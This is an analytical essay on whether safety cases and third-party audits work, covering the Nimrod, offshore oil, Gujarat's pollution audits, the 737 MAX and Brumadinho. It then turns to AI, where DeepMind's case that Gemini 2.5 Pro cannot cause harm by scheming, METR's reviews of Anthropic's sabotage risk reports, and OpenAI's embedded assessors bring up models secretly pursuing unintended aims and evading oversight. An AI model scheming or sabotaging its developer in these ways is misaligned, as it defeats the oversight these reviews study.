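Nancy Leveson, an American specialist in system safety, drew heavily on the Nimrod accident in a 2011 paper, *The use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*. Americans were then debating whether to require safety cases offshore, after the Deepwater Horizon oil rig disaster of 2010. Peter Wilkinson, who was advising the US Chemical Safety Board on its Deepwater Horizon investigation, replied in December 2011 with a review under the same title. He was defending a system he had helped to build, having worked on Britain's offshore regime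 and led the design of Australia's offshore safety regulator.

Leveson and Wilkinson agree that people who write safety cases are prone to confirmation bias. Wilkinson replies that this is why the British and Australian regimes rely on a regulator to challenge each safety case, and he thinks Leveson pays too little attention to that role. The Nimrod accident supports both points. The safety case assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe, and the adviser who should have challenged it didn't read the reports.

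Leveson and Wilkinson disagree most sharply about accidents. Leveson wrote that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had much higher accident rates. Wilkinson objects that she gives no source and that published North Sea figures do not support her claim. But the figures he cites begin in the late 1990s, several years after the safety case regime began, so they cannot show what changed when it started. Comparing industries would not settle the question either, because governments tend to require safety cases where the work is already dangerous. A single disaster can also dominate the figures. *Offshore Safety Management Systems*, an appraisal of Cullen's report and the regulations, notes that major disasters have pushed up the North Sea's fatality statistics.

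The table gives Wilkinson's replies to some of her other points.

| Leveson's point | Wilkinson's reply |
|---|---|
| It is hard to provide evidence that something is safe | Fixed rules have the same difficulty, since they promise safety to anyone who follows them |
| Companies have pressed for this style of regulation | Safety cases were not cheap or easy for companies, and the offshore regime came from Cullen's inquiry |
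| American nuclear submarines are a useful comparison | One organisation runs a fairly uniform fleet, so detailed rules can work there; offshore installations differ widely |
| The Nimrod shows how safety cases fail | The Nimrod's was a seriously flawed kind of safety case, and she relies on it too much |
| Safety cases need several improvements | Most are sensible, but mature regimes such as Britain's and Australia's already apply them |

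Wilkinson's reply about the Nimrod is the least convincing. If badly made safety cases do not count against the method, then no accident could be evidence against it. A government that requires safety cases will get some bad ones, and it needs to know how many to expect and whether anyone will catch them. His reply about improvements may hold for offshore oil, but the Military Aviation Authority's audits show it did not hold for every British regulator.

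Wilkinson and Leveson both accept that there is little rigorous evidence about safety cases. Wilkinson adds that nobody can easily prove that a safety case prevented an accident. Everyday injuries are more common than major disasters, but they are a poor guide to the risk of one. Wilkinson wishes Leveson had quoted more from a 2003 review for HSE by the consultancy Vectra. It found good support for the claim that safety cases help companies identify and control hazards, partly because some companies had never examined their operations so systematically. Opinions were more divided on whether the benefits justified the cost. The review covered literature on perceived benefits, so it does not show that accidents fell.

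### What the offshore regulator measured

In 1995, HSE had tried to measure the effect of its regime using 13 safety cases that estimated the risk of death before and after planned repairs. Across the installations they covered, where about 2,250 people worked, the expected number of deaths fell from 4 a year to about 1.2.

Those death figures were the operators' own predictions. If a safety case had overlooked a hazard, as the Nimrod's effectively did, neither the "before" nor the "after" figure would include it. HSE argued that many errors would cancel out when the two figures were compared. That is reasonable for errors that affect both figures equally, but overestimating how well a repair will work affects only the "after" figure. Three old platforms accounted for 82 per cent of the predicted improvement, and their owners were also modifying them for commercial reasons.

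HSE's survey of managers shows how hard it is to separate the effect of the regulations from that of Cullen's report, which companies had begun to act on before the law changed. Nine of 21 companies said the regulations had directly influenced their systems for managing safety, while ten of the others gave more credit to the report. HSE estimated that complying with the regulations had cost £1.2 billion to £1.4 billion by the end of 1995.

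Of the 1,102 workers who returned a questionnaire, 72 per cent said that requiring an accepted safety case made them more confident that somebody was managing or reducing the risks. But more than a fifth mistakenly thought HSE wrote the safety cases. The workers' confidence may have been justified, but it is not evidence that they were safer, because a poor safety case could also have produced it.

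The strongest evidence in the evaluation is a list of changes that followed HSE's objections. By March 1995 HSE's assessors had raised 588 serious issues, 13 of which the company concerned had to resolve before HSE would accept its safety case. One operator replaced six mooring lines on a floating platform. Another agreed to protect the routes to its lifeboats from heat. The owner of a drilling rig could not show that the risks to its workers were tolerable and would not commit to improvements. It withdrew the safety case and stopped offering the rig for work in Britain.

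In these examples, a regulator used safety cases to find faults and, in one instance, to keep a system out of use. The examples don't show whether ordinary inspections would have found the same faults for less money.

### Claims that few people have tested

In *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?* (2020), Ibrahim Habli, Rob Alexander and Richard Hawkins judge the evidence for the value of safety cases to be weak. Researchers have produced many notations, software tools and ways of calculating confidence, but have done very little work on whether safety cases make anything safer. This criticism comes from within the field, since all three work at the University of York, where colleagues developed much of the theory of safety cases.

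Habli and colleagues start from a 2017 study for NASA, which collected seven claims that supporters of safety cases make. Among these are that safety cases are more comprehensive than conventional methods alone, organise information better, make it clearer who is responsible for what and offer an efficient route to certification. The study relied on interviews and earlier publications, few of which contained systematic observations. Habli and colleagues consider the seven claims too broad to test as they stand. Mallory Graydon turned them into narrower hypotheses in 2020, but Habli and colleagues think these do not form a coherent theory.

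They also object to asking only whether safety cases work, because a safety case takes money and attention from other safety activities and has to do more good than those would. Few companies would pay to do the same safety work twice by different methods, which rules out most experiments.

Habli and colleagues sketch a study, which might be feasible, comparing three ways of justifying aircraft software: a structured safety case, a detailed log of hazards, and the documents that an established software standard requires. Researchers would ask engineers whether each method improved their understanding of how the software could fail, then count safety incidents over five years. Habli and colleagues suggest that a more rigorous argument might reduce incidents with software that steers an unmanned aircraft on the ground, but make little difference for ordinary braking software, which engineers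 know well. If so, safety cases would be most useful for new kinds of system, where companies have the least experience of writing them.

### What an inquiry cannot observe

Accident inquiries cannot show on their own whether careful safety cases prevent accidents, because they examine only systems that failed. If half of all safety cases were as careless as the Nimrod's, about half of all inquiries would find a careless one even if quality had no effect on accidents. To learn whether quality matters, researchers would also have to grade the safety cases of similar systems that had no accident, preferably without knowing which systems had failed.

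Hindsight is another difficulty. Haddon-Cave knew which hazard mattered, H73, whereas the project team had a long list. A grade of "improbable" can look foolish after a fire even if it was a fair estimate beforehand. But many of his findings do not depend on knowing about the fire. Anyone who opened the reports in 2004 could have seen that BAE Systems had left 40 per cent of the hazards open.

The physical cause also remains partly uncertain, because most of the wreckage disappeared before investigators could examine it. BAE Systems said nobody would ever determine the cause conclusively, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. The coroner and Haddon-Cave disagreed about where the fuel came from. This uncertainty matters less for judging the safety case, since a competent one should have dealt with both the fuel and the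 hot ducting.

Inquiries investigate only accidents that happened, so they don't cover those that good safety cases prevented. The nearest substitute is a regulator's record of what it refused or made companies change, such as HSE's list. Even with such a record, nobody can tell whether an accident would have happened without the regulator's intervention, for example whether the old mooring lines would have broken.

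## Who pays and who appoints the auditor

The Nimrod's safety case had an independent adviser who approved the work without reading the reports. Such an adviser may be careless, but may also have a reason to please the client. In most industries the company under audit chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor who reports problems may lose a customer.

The strongest evidence on whether it matters who pays and appoints the auditor comes from *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), a randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat. The trial changed how some factories got their pollution auditors and compared them with factories that kept hiring their own.

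### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court required the more polluting kinds of factory to submit an audit every year. Each factory hired an audit firm, whose staff visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured the pollution and sent a report to the factory and the state regulator.

The scheme required audit teams to have scientific qualifications and to get a new certificate every two years. A firm could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, and could lose its certificate for a false report. Despite these safeguards, regulators, auditors and factories all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper one at a typical textile factory cost about 40,000, so some auditors presumably skipped some measurements. The regulator hardly used the reports because it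 did not trust them.

The trial ran in 2009 and 2010 and covered all 473 eligible factories in two industrial regions. About half of them, picked at random, moved to a new system.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The factory | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The factory, about 24,000 rupees on average | A common pool, 45,000 rupees on average |
| Who checked the auditor | Hardly anyone | Engineering colleges, which repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning |
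| Reward for accuracy | None | From the second year, between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees an audit, depending on how well the auditor's readings matched the repeat checks |

Near the end of the trial, the colleges also repeated measurements at factories under the old system. The next table compares the colleges' readings with the auditors', using percentages calculated from Duflo and colleagues' main estimates.

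| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the legal limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Readings within the legal limit, according to repeat checks | 56% | 62% |
| Difference | 29 points | 5 points |

The new system therefore removed about 80 per cent of the false reports of compliance. Under the old system, auditors had tended to report readings just below the limit. For soot and dust from boilers, 73 per cent of their readings fell between three-quarters of the limit and the limit, compared with 19 per cent of the repeat readings.

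Several audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more violations at the factories where the new rules applied. Better auditors therefore do not explain the improvement, since the same firms could evidently do honest work when they had a reason to.

The factories also became cleaner. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories under the new system (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the fall was in water pollution, with no clear change in air pollution. Limiting the influence of a few extremely dirty factories reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14, although Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

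When audits were honest, only the dirtiest factories cut their pollution, and the share of factories within the limit barely rose. This fits the way the regulator punished violations, because it was much more likely to act against the worst polluters. It threatened closure or cut off the electricity in more than 70 per cent of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 per cent of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

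### Why nobody knows which change worked

There were too few factories to test the parts of the new system separately, so every factory in it got the whole package, and the trial cannot show how much each part contributed. Some parts would probably have failed alone. An auditor who got higher pay but faced no checks could have kept the extra money and gone on inventing numbers. Repeat checks would have been weaker if factories could still hire auditors known for leniency.

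The timing gives some evidence that the bonuses had an effect. When they began, at the start of the second year, reported pollution jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at factories under the new system compared with the others. But anything else that changed for those factories at the same time could have caused the jump. Tentative evidence also suggests that the checks mattered by themselves, because audit firms reported more accurately at factories under the old system after an unexpected check at one of their clients.

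Two years may also be too short for the new system's weaknesses to appear. For example, the colleges that repeated the readings could eventually start colluding with the auditors. Pollution readings are also unusually easy to check, because another team can visit the same chimney a week later, whereas no instrument can measure whether an engineer was right to call a hazard tolerable.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

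Aircraft certification in the United States relies partly on the manufacturer's own staff. The law lets the FAA delegate work to qualified Boeing employees, known as authorised representatives. Boeing pays these employees, but they check on the FAA's behalf that a design meets the rules. The FAA has delegated work to industry for more than 50 years because its staff is limited and the manufacturer's engineers know the product best. Regulators in other countries do the same.

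The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which made it less stable in some conditions. Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically, and let it act on readings from a single sensor. In October 2018 and March 2019, false readings set off MCAS repeatedly on two flights, and both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes what people at Boeing knew and how little of it reached the FAA.

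| Date | What people at Boeing knew or did | What reached the FAA |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | A test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and found the result "catastrophic"; federal guidance assumes four seconds | Four representatives knew of the result, but investigators found no evidence that any of them told the FAA |
| 2013 | Employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might mean more certification work and pilot training | A representative agreed to the plan; investigators found no evidence that he or she told the FAA |
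| March 2016 | Managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power at low speed, and hours later Boeing asked to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual | FAA officials approved the removal without knowing about the redesign |
| 2016 | A representative raised concerns about repeated activation and faulty sensor data | The representative raised them only inside Boeing |

Boeing was competing with a new Airbus model, and senior managers kept a countdown clock in their conference room. In a November 2016 company survey, 39 per cent of the representatives who replied said they had felt "undue pressure", and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it. The FAA certified the aircraft on 8 March 2017, which allowed Boeing to deliver it, and it entered passenger service that May.

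The weak check plausibly brought this deployment forward. Boeing's employees expected more certification work if they presented MCAS as new, and they avoided at least some of it. Nobody can tell how long the extra work would have taken or whether it would have exposed the fault.

Democratic staff wrote the House report and examined delegation only at Boeing, so the report does not show that delegation usually fails. But the Department of Transportation's inspector general also found serious weaknesses. According to the inspector general's report, *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, Boeing and the FAA followed the established process, yet the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. In some cases where the representatives stayed silent, no rule required them to pass on what they knew.

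Moving the work to public employees would not have been enough by itself. In other disputes, including one about lightning protection on the 787, FAA managers overruled their own technical experts in Boeing's favor. Even after the two crashes, Boeing inappropriately influenced the FAA's simulator tests of how fast pilots react to an MCAS failure, according to Senate Commerce Committee staff.

### The dam at Brumadinho

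On 25 January 2019 a dam holding back waste from an iron ore mine collapsed near Brumadinho, Brazil, killing 270 people. The mine belonged to Vale, one of the world's largest mining companies. In 2018 the Brazilian arm of TÜV SÜD, a German certification company, had declared the dam stable.

Vale chose and paid TÜV SÜD, and also gave it other consulting work. Brazilian prosecutors and the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which sued Vale in 2022, accused Vale of obtaining a certificate that the evidence did not support. TÜV SÜD's engineers had calculated a safety factor of 1.09, meaning the dam was only 9 per cent stronger than the load it had to bear. Specialists had recommended to Vale a factor of at least 1.3. Another engineering firm, Tractebel, had refused to sign a stability declaration, and Vale used TÜV SÜD instead.

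The engineers also knew that the mine depended on their signature. In May 2018, one of them wrote in an email that he expected the dam to fail the assessment and that a refusal to sign would stop work at the mine immediately. He also expected Vale to press them to sign. With the certificate, the mine kept running, and its offices and canteen below the dam stayed in use.

TÜV SÜD has denied legal responsibility, and Vale settled the American case in 2023 without a trial. If the accusations are right, the outside auditor at Brumadinho saw the problem and signed anyway, because Vale could take its business elsewhere. That differs from the failure at Boeing, where employees saw problems that the FAA never heard about.

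### How financial auditing responded to its own failures

Every company that sells shares to the public in the United States needs an auditor to check its accounts. The energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts. In 2000, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned more from Enron for consulting and other services than for the audit.

Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. It restricted the other services that auditors may sell to the companies they audit, and required the partner in charge of an audit to hand over to a colleague after five years. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a non-profit body that decides which firms may audit listed companies, inspects their work and can fine them. Three former heads of the SEC also wanted companies to change audit firms regularly, but Congress did not require it.

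The board's inspectors re-examine a selection of completed audits. In 2024 they found that auditors had signed without enough evidence in about 39 per cent of these audits, down from 46 per cent in 2023. Accounts can be accurate even if the auditor did too little to check them, so the share of company accounts that are wrong may be much lower. Inspectors also concentrate on riskier audits, so the average audit is probably better. Still, the figures show that more than twenty years after the reform, auditors often do inadequate work even when they know an inspector may look at it.

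Companies still hire and pay their auditors under the act, and Duflo and colleagues knew of no reform before their trial that had fundamentally changed this incentive. They point to evidence from credit ratings, where companies usually pay for the ratings of their own debt. One study compared an agency that borrowers pay with one that investors pay. Their ratings differed more when the borrower-paid agency had more business at stake.

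Financial auditing now serves as a model for AI auditing. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes an "auditor of auditors" like the one in financial auditing, and rules to stop AI companies from shopping for a lenient auditor.

### Conditions for a credible audit

These cases suggest six conditions. The Gujarat trial supports the first three in combination. The evidence for the other three is weaker because it comes mainly from single failures.

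1. The company under audit does not choose the auditor or make payment depend on the result. Gujarat's auditors became far more honest once they had nothing to gain from leniency, while Vale could replace a firm that refused to sign.
2. The fee covers the work. Under the old system in Gujarat, the usual price was too low to pay for the measurements.
3. Someone else repeats part of the audit without warning, and bad work costs the auditor something. Gujarat already had qualifications, limits on repeat business and a penalty for false reports, but they achieved little when hardly anybody checked.
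4. The auditor sees what the company's engineers know, and anyone who finds a serious danger must tell the person who decides on release. Four of Boeing's representatives knew about the simulator result, and the FAA apparently did not.
5. The approval covers only the version that the auditor examined. FAA officials agreed to take MCAS out of the manual without knowing that Boeing had just made it more powerful.
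6. Somebody is able and willing to act on a bad report. In Gujarat, only the factories that faced severe penalties cut their pollution.

Repeat checks can work without covering every audit. If each audit has a one in five chance of being checked again, an auditor who falsifies ten has an 89 per cent chance of having at least one of them checked (1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 0.89). For an auditor who falsifies two, the chance is only 36 per cent. Occasional checks are therefore a weak deterrent in an industry with few products and audits, such as the most advanced AI, where a regulator would have to check most audits.

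### What independence costs

Independent audits cost more. Duflo and colleagues estimate that the new system cost about $1,300 more per factory, including the pollution-control equipment factories bought, and produced about $7,300 in benefits from cleaner air and water. They call these estimates far from definitive because they had to assume how much harm the pollution does and could count only part of what factories spent on reducing it.

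Competent auditors can be harder to find than the money to pay them. The researchers in Gujarat could assign auditors at random because dozens of firms could do the work and more volunteered than the trial needed. But few people outside Boeing could have assessed MCAS, and World of Aviation reported that the FAA office overseeing the company had just 47 employees. In a specialised field, the few competent auditors may all have worked for the company, or hope to. An assigned auditor also needs time to learn how a complicated company works, so Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments in such fields should last longer than a year. Longer assignments also give auditors more time to grow close to the company's staff.

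If a company's own employees were kept out of certification, the process would lose their knowledge. In 2015, one of Boeing's representatives asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. An outsider might not have known enough to ask. The FAA could instead keep such employees in the process, require them to report safety concerns directly to the agency, and protect them from retaliation. The survey of Boeing's representatives suggests that requiring them to report would not work well without that protection, because many already feared the consequences of speaking up.

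An independent audit can also delay the release of a safe product, but a certificate whose claims nobody has properly tested can cause a delay later. The FAA grounded the 737 MAX three days after the second crash, and the aircraft was still out of service 18 months later.

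## Outside reviews of AI developers' safety claims

Outsiders have begun to examine AI companies' safety claims, though nobody has repeated the Gujarat trial with these companies. Some reviewers work only from published documents. Others have seen unreleased models and interviewed staff, on terms they had to negotiate with the company.

### How safety cases came to AI

Safety cases came to AI in 2024, when Joshua Clymer and colleagues, and later Buhl and colleagues, proposed that developers write one before deploying a powerful model. Both groups justified the idea by pointing to industries that already used safety cases. The UK's AI Security Institute made them a research topic the same year, and its researchers have since drafted templates, including one for arguing that a model cannot carry out serious cyberattacks. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have written safety cases into their safety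 policies.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object that AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" but little of the method. Engineers in other industries start a safety case with the design, but most proposals for AI start with a finished model. The developer tests it, finds nothing dangerous and argues that it is therefore safe to deploy. Feakins and colleagues compare this with aircraft engines, which manufacturers also test, for example against bird strikes. They argue that an engine is safe mainly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development.

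Earlier in development, an AI developer could also change how it trains a model so that it learns less about chemical or biological weapons, or decide against a new design that would make the model's reasoning harder to read. Most of those options are gone once the model is finished. By then the company has also paid for the training, so a failed safety case costs it far more than it would have at the design stage. The people who write and judge a late safety case therefore have more reason to accept a weak one.

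The criticism also weakens the original reason for using safety cases in AI, which was their record in other industries. That record is irrelevant if AI developers use a different method, and it was never strong evidence, as Habli himself argued in 2020.

However, Feakins and colleagues may expect too much of early design. An engineer can choose a stronger alloy and predict fairly well what it will do, but nobody can yet predict in detail how a change in training will affect a large model. AI developers therefore have to rely more on testing the finished product. This unpredictability is also a reason to doubt any AI safety case that claims very high confidence, no matter when the developer started it.

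Ryan Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, has a different objection. According to Feakins and colleagues, he thinks safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. The writer of a safety case is prone to confirmation bias, and colleagues who read the finished argument may believe it more than the results justify.

Feakins and colleagues reply that a good safety case does collect evidence about risk throughout development. They think Greenblatt's complaint applies to safety cases written at the end to approve a decision. The Nimrod case partly supports their view, since its safety case came three decades after the aircraft. But people who start early can become attached to their design, so better timing does not remove the bias. Another remedy is to have outsiders try to prove the argument wrong.

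### The review of DeepMind's safety case

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, did this with a safety case that Google DeepMind had published in 2025 for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. DeepMind argued that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing aims its developer did not intend. The argument has two parts:

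- To cause severe harm in this way, a model would need both situational awareness, an understanding of its own circumstances, and the stealth of the most skilled humans.
- Gemini 2.5 Pro does poorly on tests of these abilities, so it lacks at least one of them.

Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the project for three months, or about four person-months in total. They had experience in safety engineering, machine learning and AI governance, although some had never worked on a safety case. DeepMind clarified its main claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end. Otherwise, the reviewers relied on published documents. They used Assurance 2.0, which Bloomfield helped to devise, so their paper is not an independent test of that method.

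The work went roughly as follows:

1. Each reviewer read the safety case alone and listed concerns, so that the group would not settle on one view too early.
2. The team checked its purpose, scope and logic.
3. They described the system for themselves, brainstormed ways it could lead to severe harm and worked out four of these in detail.
4. They judged how strongly the test results supported DeepMind's claims, and searched for counter-examples to the theory behind them.
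5. They wrote three counter-cases against important parts of the argument.

They soon found that DeepMind had left basic terms undefined.

| What DeepMind left unclear | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| How much harm is "severe" | The reviewers had to supply a definition: losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from one incident |
| Whether "the model" includes tools, long-term memory and safeguards | A model with tools can do more than the same model without them |
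| Whether "internal deployment" means DeepMind or all of Google | Google has about 185,000 employees and runs Search, Gmail and Android |
| Whether the claim covers mistakes, or scheming combined with human misuse | The main claim is broad enough for a reader to assume that it does |
| How long the safety case stays valid | DeepMind is working to improve some of the abilities that it says the model lacks |

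The most serious objection concerns the first part of the argument. DeepMind claimed that people under ordinary workplace oversight cannot cause severe harm, and inferred that a model under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to do so. It said that threat modelling and examples supported this claim, but the reviewers found only a short paragraph comparing AI with human employees.

They also found counter-examples. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In August 2012 faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million. In both cases, one bad change got past the ordinary controls without any stealth.

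Only CrowdStrike's losses meet the reviewers' threshold of $1 billion, but one counterexample is enough to refute DeepMind's claim, which allowed no exceptions. DeepMind could answer that both incidents were accidents and that its safety case concerns deliberate harm, which supervisors may be better at catching. It would then need evidence that they are. Without the original claim as a premise, the model's poor stealth scores no longer show that it is safe, and the whole argument depends on the model's lack of situational awareness. The reviewers thought DeepMind's sources supported only the weaker claim that situational awareness comes in degrees and matters for safety.

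The test results moderately supported the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not reliably show these abilities on DeepMind's tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked them in deployment. The reviewers reported these judgements in words rather than as probabilities, because probabilities would have been highly subjective and the tests overlapped. The two people who weighed the evidence found that the exercise made them think carefully, but that its results were not directly useful. DeepMind had itself listed some defeaters, but it did not estimate how much risk they left or explain why that risk was acceptable.

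The reviewers argued in their counter-cases that tests of behaviour cannot by themselves justify deploying a system this critical, and that DeepMind had not specified the human oversight it relied on. They also wanted evidence about how the company develops and manages its models, which is the kind of evidence regulators expect in aviation and nuclear power. Feakins and colleagues had reached much the same conclusion without examining a particular model.

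The reviewers could not tell from DeepMind's safety policy or its published description of Gemini 2.5 Pro whether DeepMind had used the safety case when it decided to deploy the model or had written it only as research. They judged it by the standard for a deployment decision, which is harsh if DeepMind meant it as an experiment. If DeepMind did rely on it, the decision rested partly on a premise that one well-known computer failure contradicts. The review came out in April 2026, about ten months after DeepMind's description of the model, so it could not have changed that decision.

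Reviewers could work faster than this. Six people working full time could do four person-months of work in about three weeks, which would fit within a delay like OpenAI's over Astra. That would allow only one round of comments, with no time for the developer to reply or repair the argument. But Barrett and colleagues say that, with closer contact, they could have sent the safety case back early and asked for the missing information before doing the rest of the review.

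They also praised DeepMind for publishing a clearer argument than most public justifications for releasing an AI model. Critics have less to examine when a company publishes less, and the reviewers acknowledged that their criticism might discourage other developers from sharing safety cases.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR, a Berkeley non-profit that assesses what AI models can do and how dangerous they are, has had much more access to a developer. Anthropic publishes risk reports, in which it estimates the danger from its models and gives its reasons. Greenblatt's objection applies less to a risk report than to a safety case, because a risk report can conclude that the danger is high. But Anthropic has argued in its reports that the risk is low or very low.

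The table shows how METR judged four of them. Sabotage here means a model acting on its own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe.

| Date of review | Subject | METR's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible |
| March 2026 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Found the evidence generally clear, but wanted more analysis in places |
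| May 2026 | Catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or a weaker model, automating research | Did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low |
| November 2026 | Catastrophe from automated research, for the models Anthropic had on 15 July | Agreed that the risk was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold |

Anthropic gave METR unpublished material for two reviews of its sabotage risk reports. For *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), it supplied drafts with and without the passages it meant to withhold from the public. For *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), it provided the full text and then a new version on 3 March. METR expected the public report to be updated to match the new version.

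The clearest disagreement came in May, in METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). METR objected to the report's argument, so the risk could still have been very low. METR again expected Anthropic to revise the public report, so unlike the DeepMind reviewers, it could influence the document it was reviewing, although the models were already in use.

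In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published in November 2026, METR agreed with Anthropic about the level of risk but disagreed about whether it had crossed a threshold. A company can be right that its current models pose little risk and still miss the point at which it promised to prepare for greater risk. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a post on his blog thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR and thought that by the autumn Anthropic had also crossed its policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of research.

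METR did this review as part of a larger study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier rate, with a possible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

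Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic had published a figure of 1.7 on its own index, and that METR got 1.9 because it had access to unreleased Anthropic models and included them. METR also saw informal polls in which employees guessed that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. It treated these as very weak evidence, because people had answered with little thought and a faster employee does not make the whole company equally faster.

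Faster development also makes a review less useful by the time it appears. METR's November review appeared 16 weeks after the date it covered. If Anthropic is really developing models twice as fast as before, its models improved as much in those weeks as they once would have in 32.

### What METR was allowed to publish

Readers cannot check most of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) for themselves. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and the assessment discloses that the company removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and say whether a finding depended on them. It also included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

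Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR.

That is a reasonable defence for a study of what speeds up AI research. Other subjects may need less secrecy. Earlier in 2026, METR studied the risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that the companies withheld nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions it points out.

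Barrett and colleagues suggest a compromise for evidence that has to stay secret. The developer would disclose that the evidence exists, explain its role in the argument and show it to trusted reviewers under controlled conditions. A second group could then check METR's interpretation without revealing the evidence to Anthropic's competitors. A second check would be worthwhile because METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

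METR depends on AI companies for access. It is funded by donations and takes no payment for its work, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, although the companies have given it access to models and credit for using them. Its criticism in May is evidence that this dependence has not silenced it. But Anthropic still decides whether to invite METR back, and nobody knows whether METR would write more critical reviews if its access were guaranteed.

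Anthropic has not firmly committed to outside review either. Its policy is to "work towards a practice of" seeking it, as quoted in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (thezvi). Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company alongside the board, could request an outside review of the August risk report but had not done so when *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) discussed the report. METR's later review covered only the section on automated research.

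### Four levels of assurance

Two audits can reach the same verdict after very different amounts of work. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026), Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to show this difference. At the lowest, AAL-1, auditors examine a system for a limited period. At the highest, AAL-4, they check it continuously, using methods that should still work if someone tries to deceive them.

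Brundage and colleagues define an audit as rigorous checking by a third party with deep and secure access to non-public information. The DeepMind review does not meet that definition because the reviewers worked almost entirely from public documents. METR's study of Anthropic comes much closer, but it was still far from the highest level because it had an end date and relied on the company's cooperation.

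They also argue that doubt about whether an AI system is trustworthy can discourage people from using a system that would do good, and makes the deployment of a dangerous one more likely. A stated level of assurance would help only if buyers and officials paid attention to it. If they treated every audit as equally reassuring, a company would have little reason to pay for more than the lowest level.

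### OpenAI's agreements with four assessors

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside an AI company with access to its staff, models and records. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to admitting embedded evaluators. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same and to give them "employee-like access".

Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that, ten days later, OpenAI set out seven principles for outside assessors, which included time to fix problems before findings are published. That delay makes sense for a security flaw that attackers could use. But if assessors find that a model is not ready for release, the delay could keep the public from learning about it until after the launch.

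On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research and METR had worked with the company before. Transluce would check OpenAI's own tests. Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of how models work internally. The table summarises the terms as quoted by thezvi.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Main terms |
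|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether training encourages models to work against their developer, whether they have done so, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed scope; a broader study of OpenAI's monitoring awaits agreement |
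| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's tests for misaligned behaviour | Six weeks; no publication of results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
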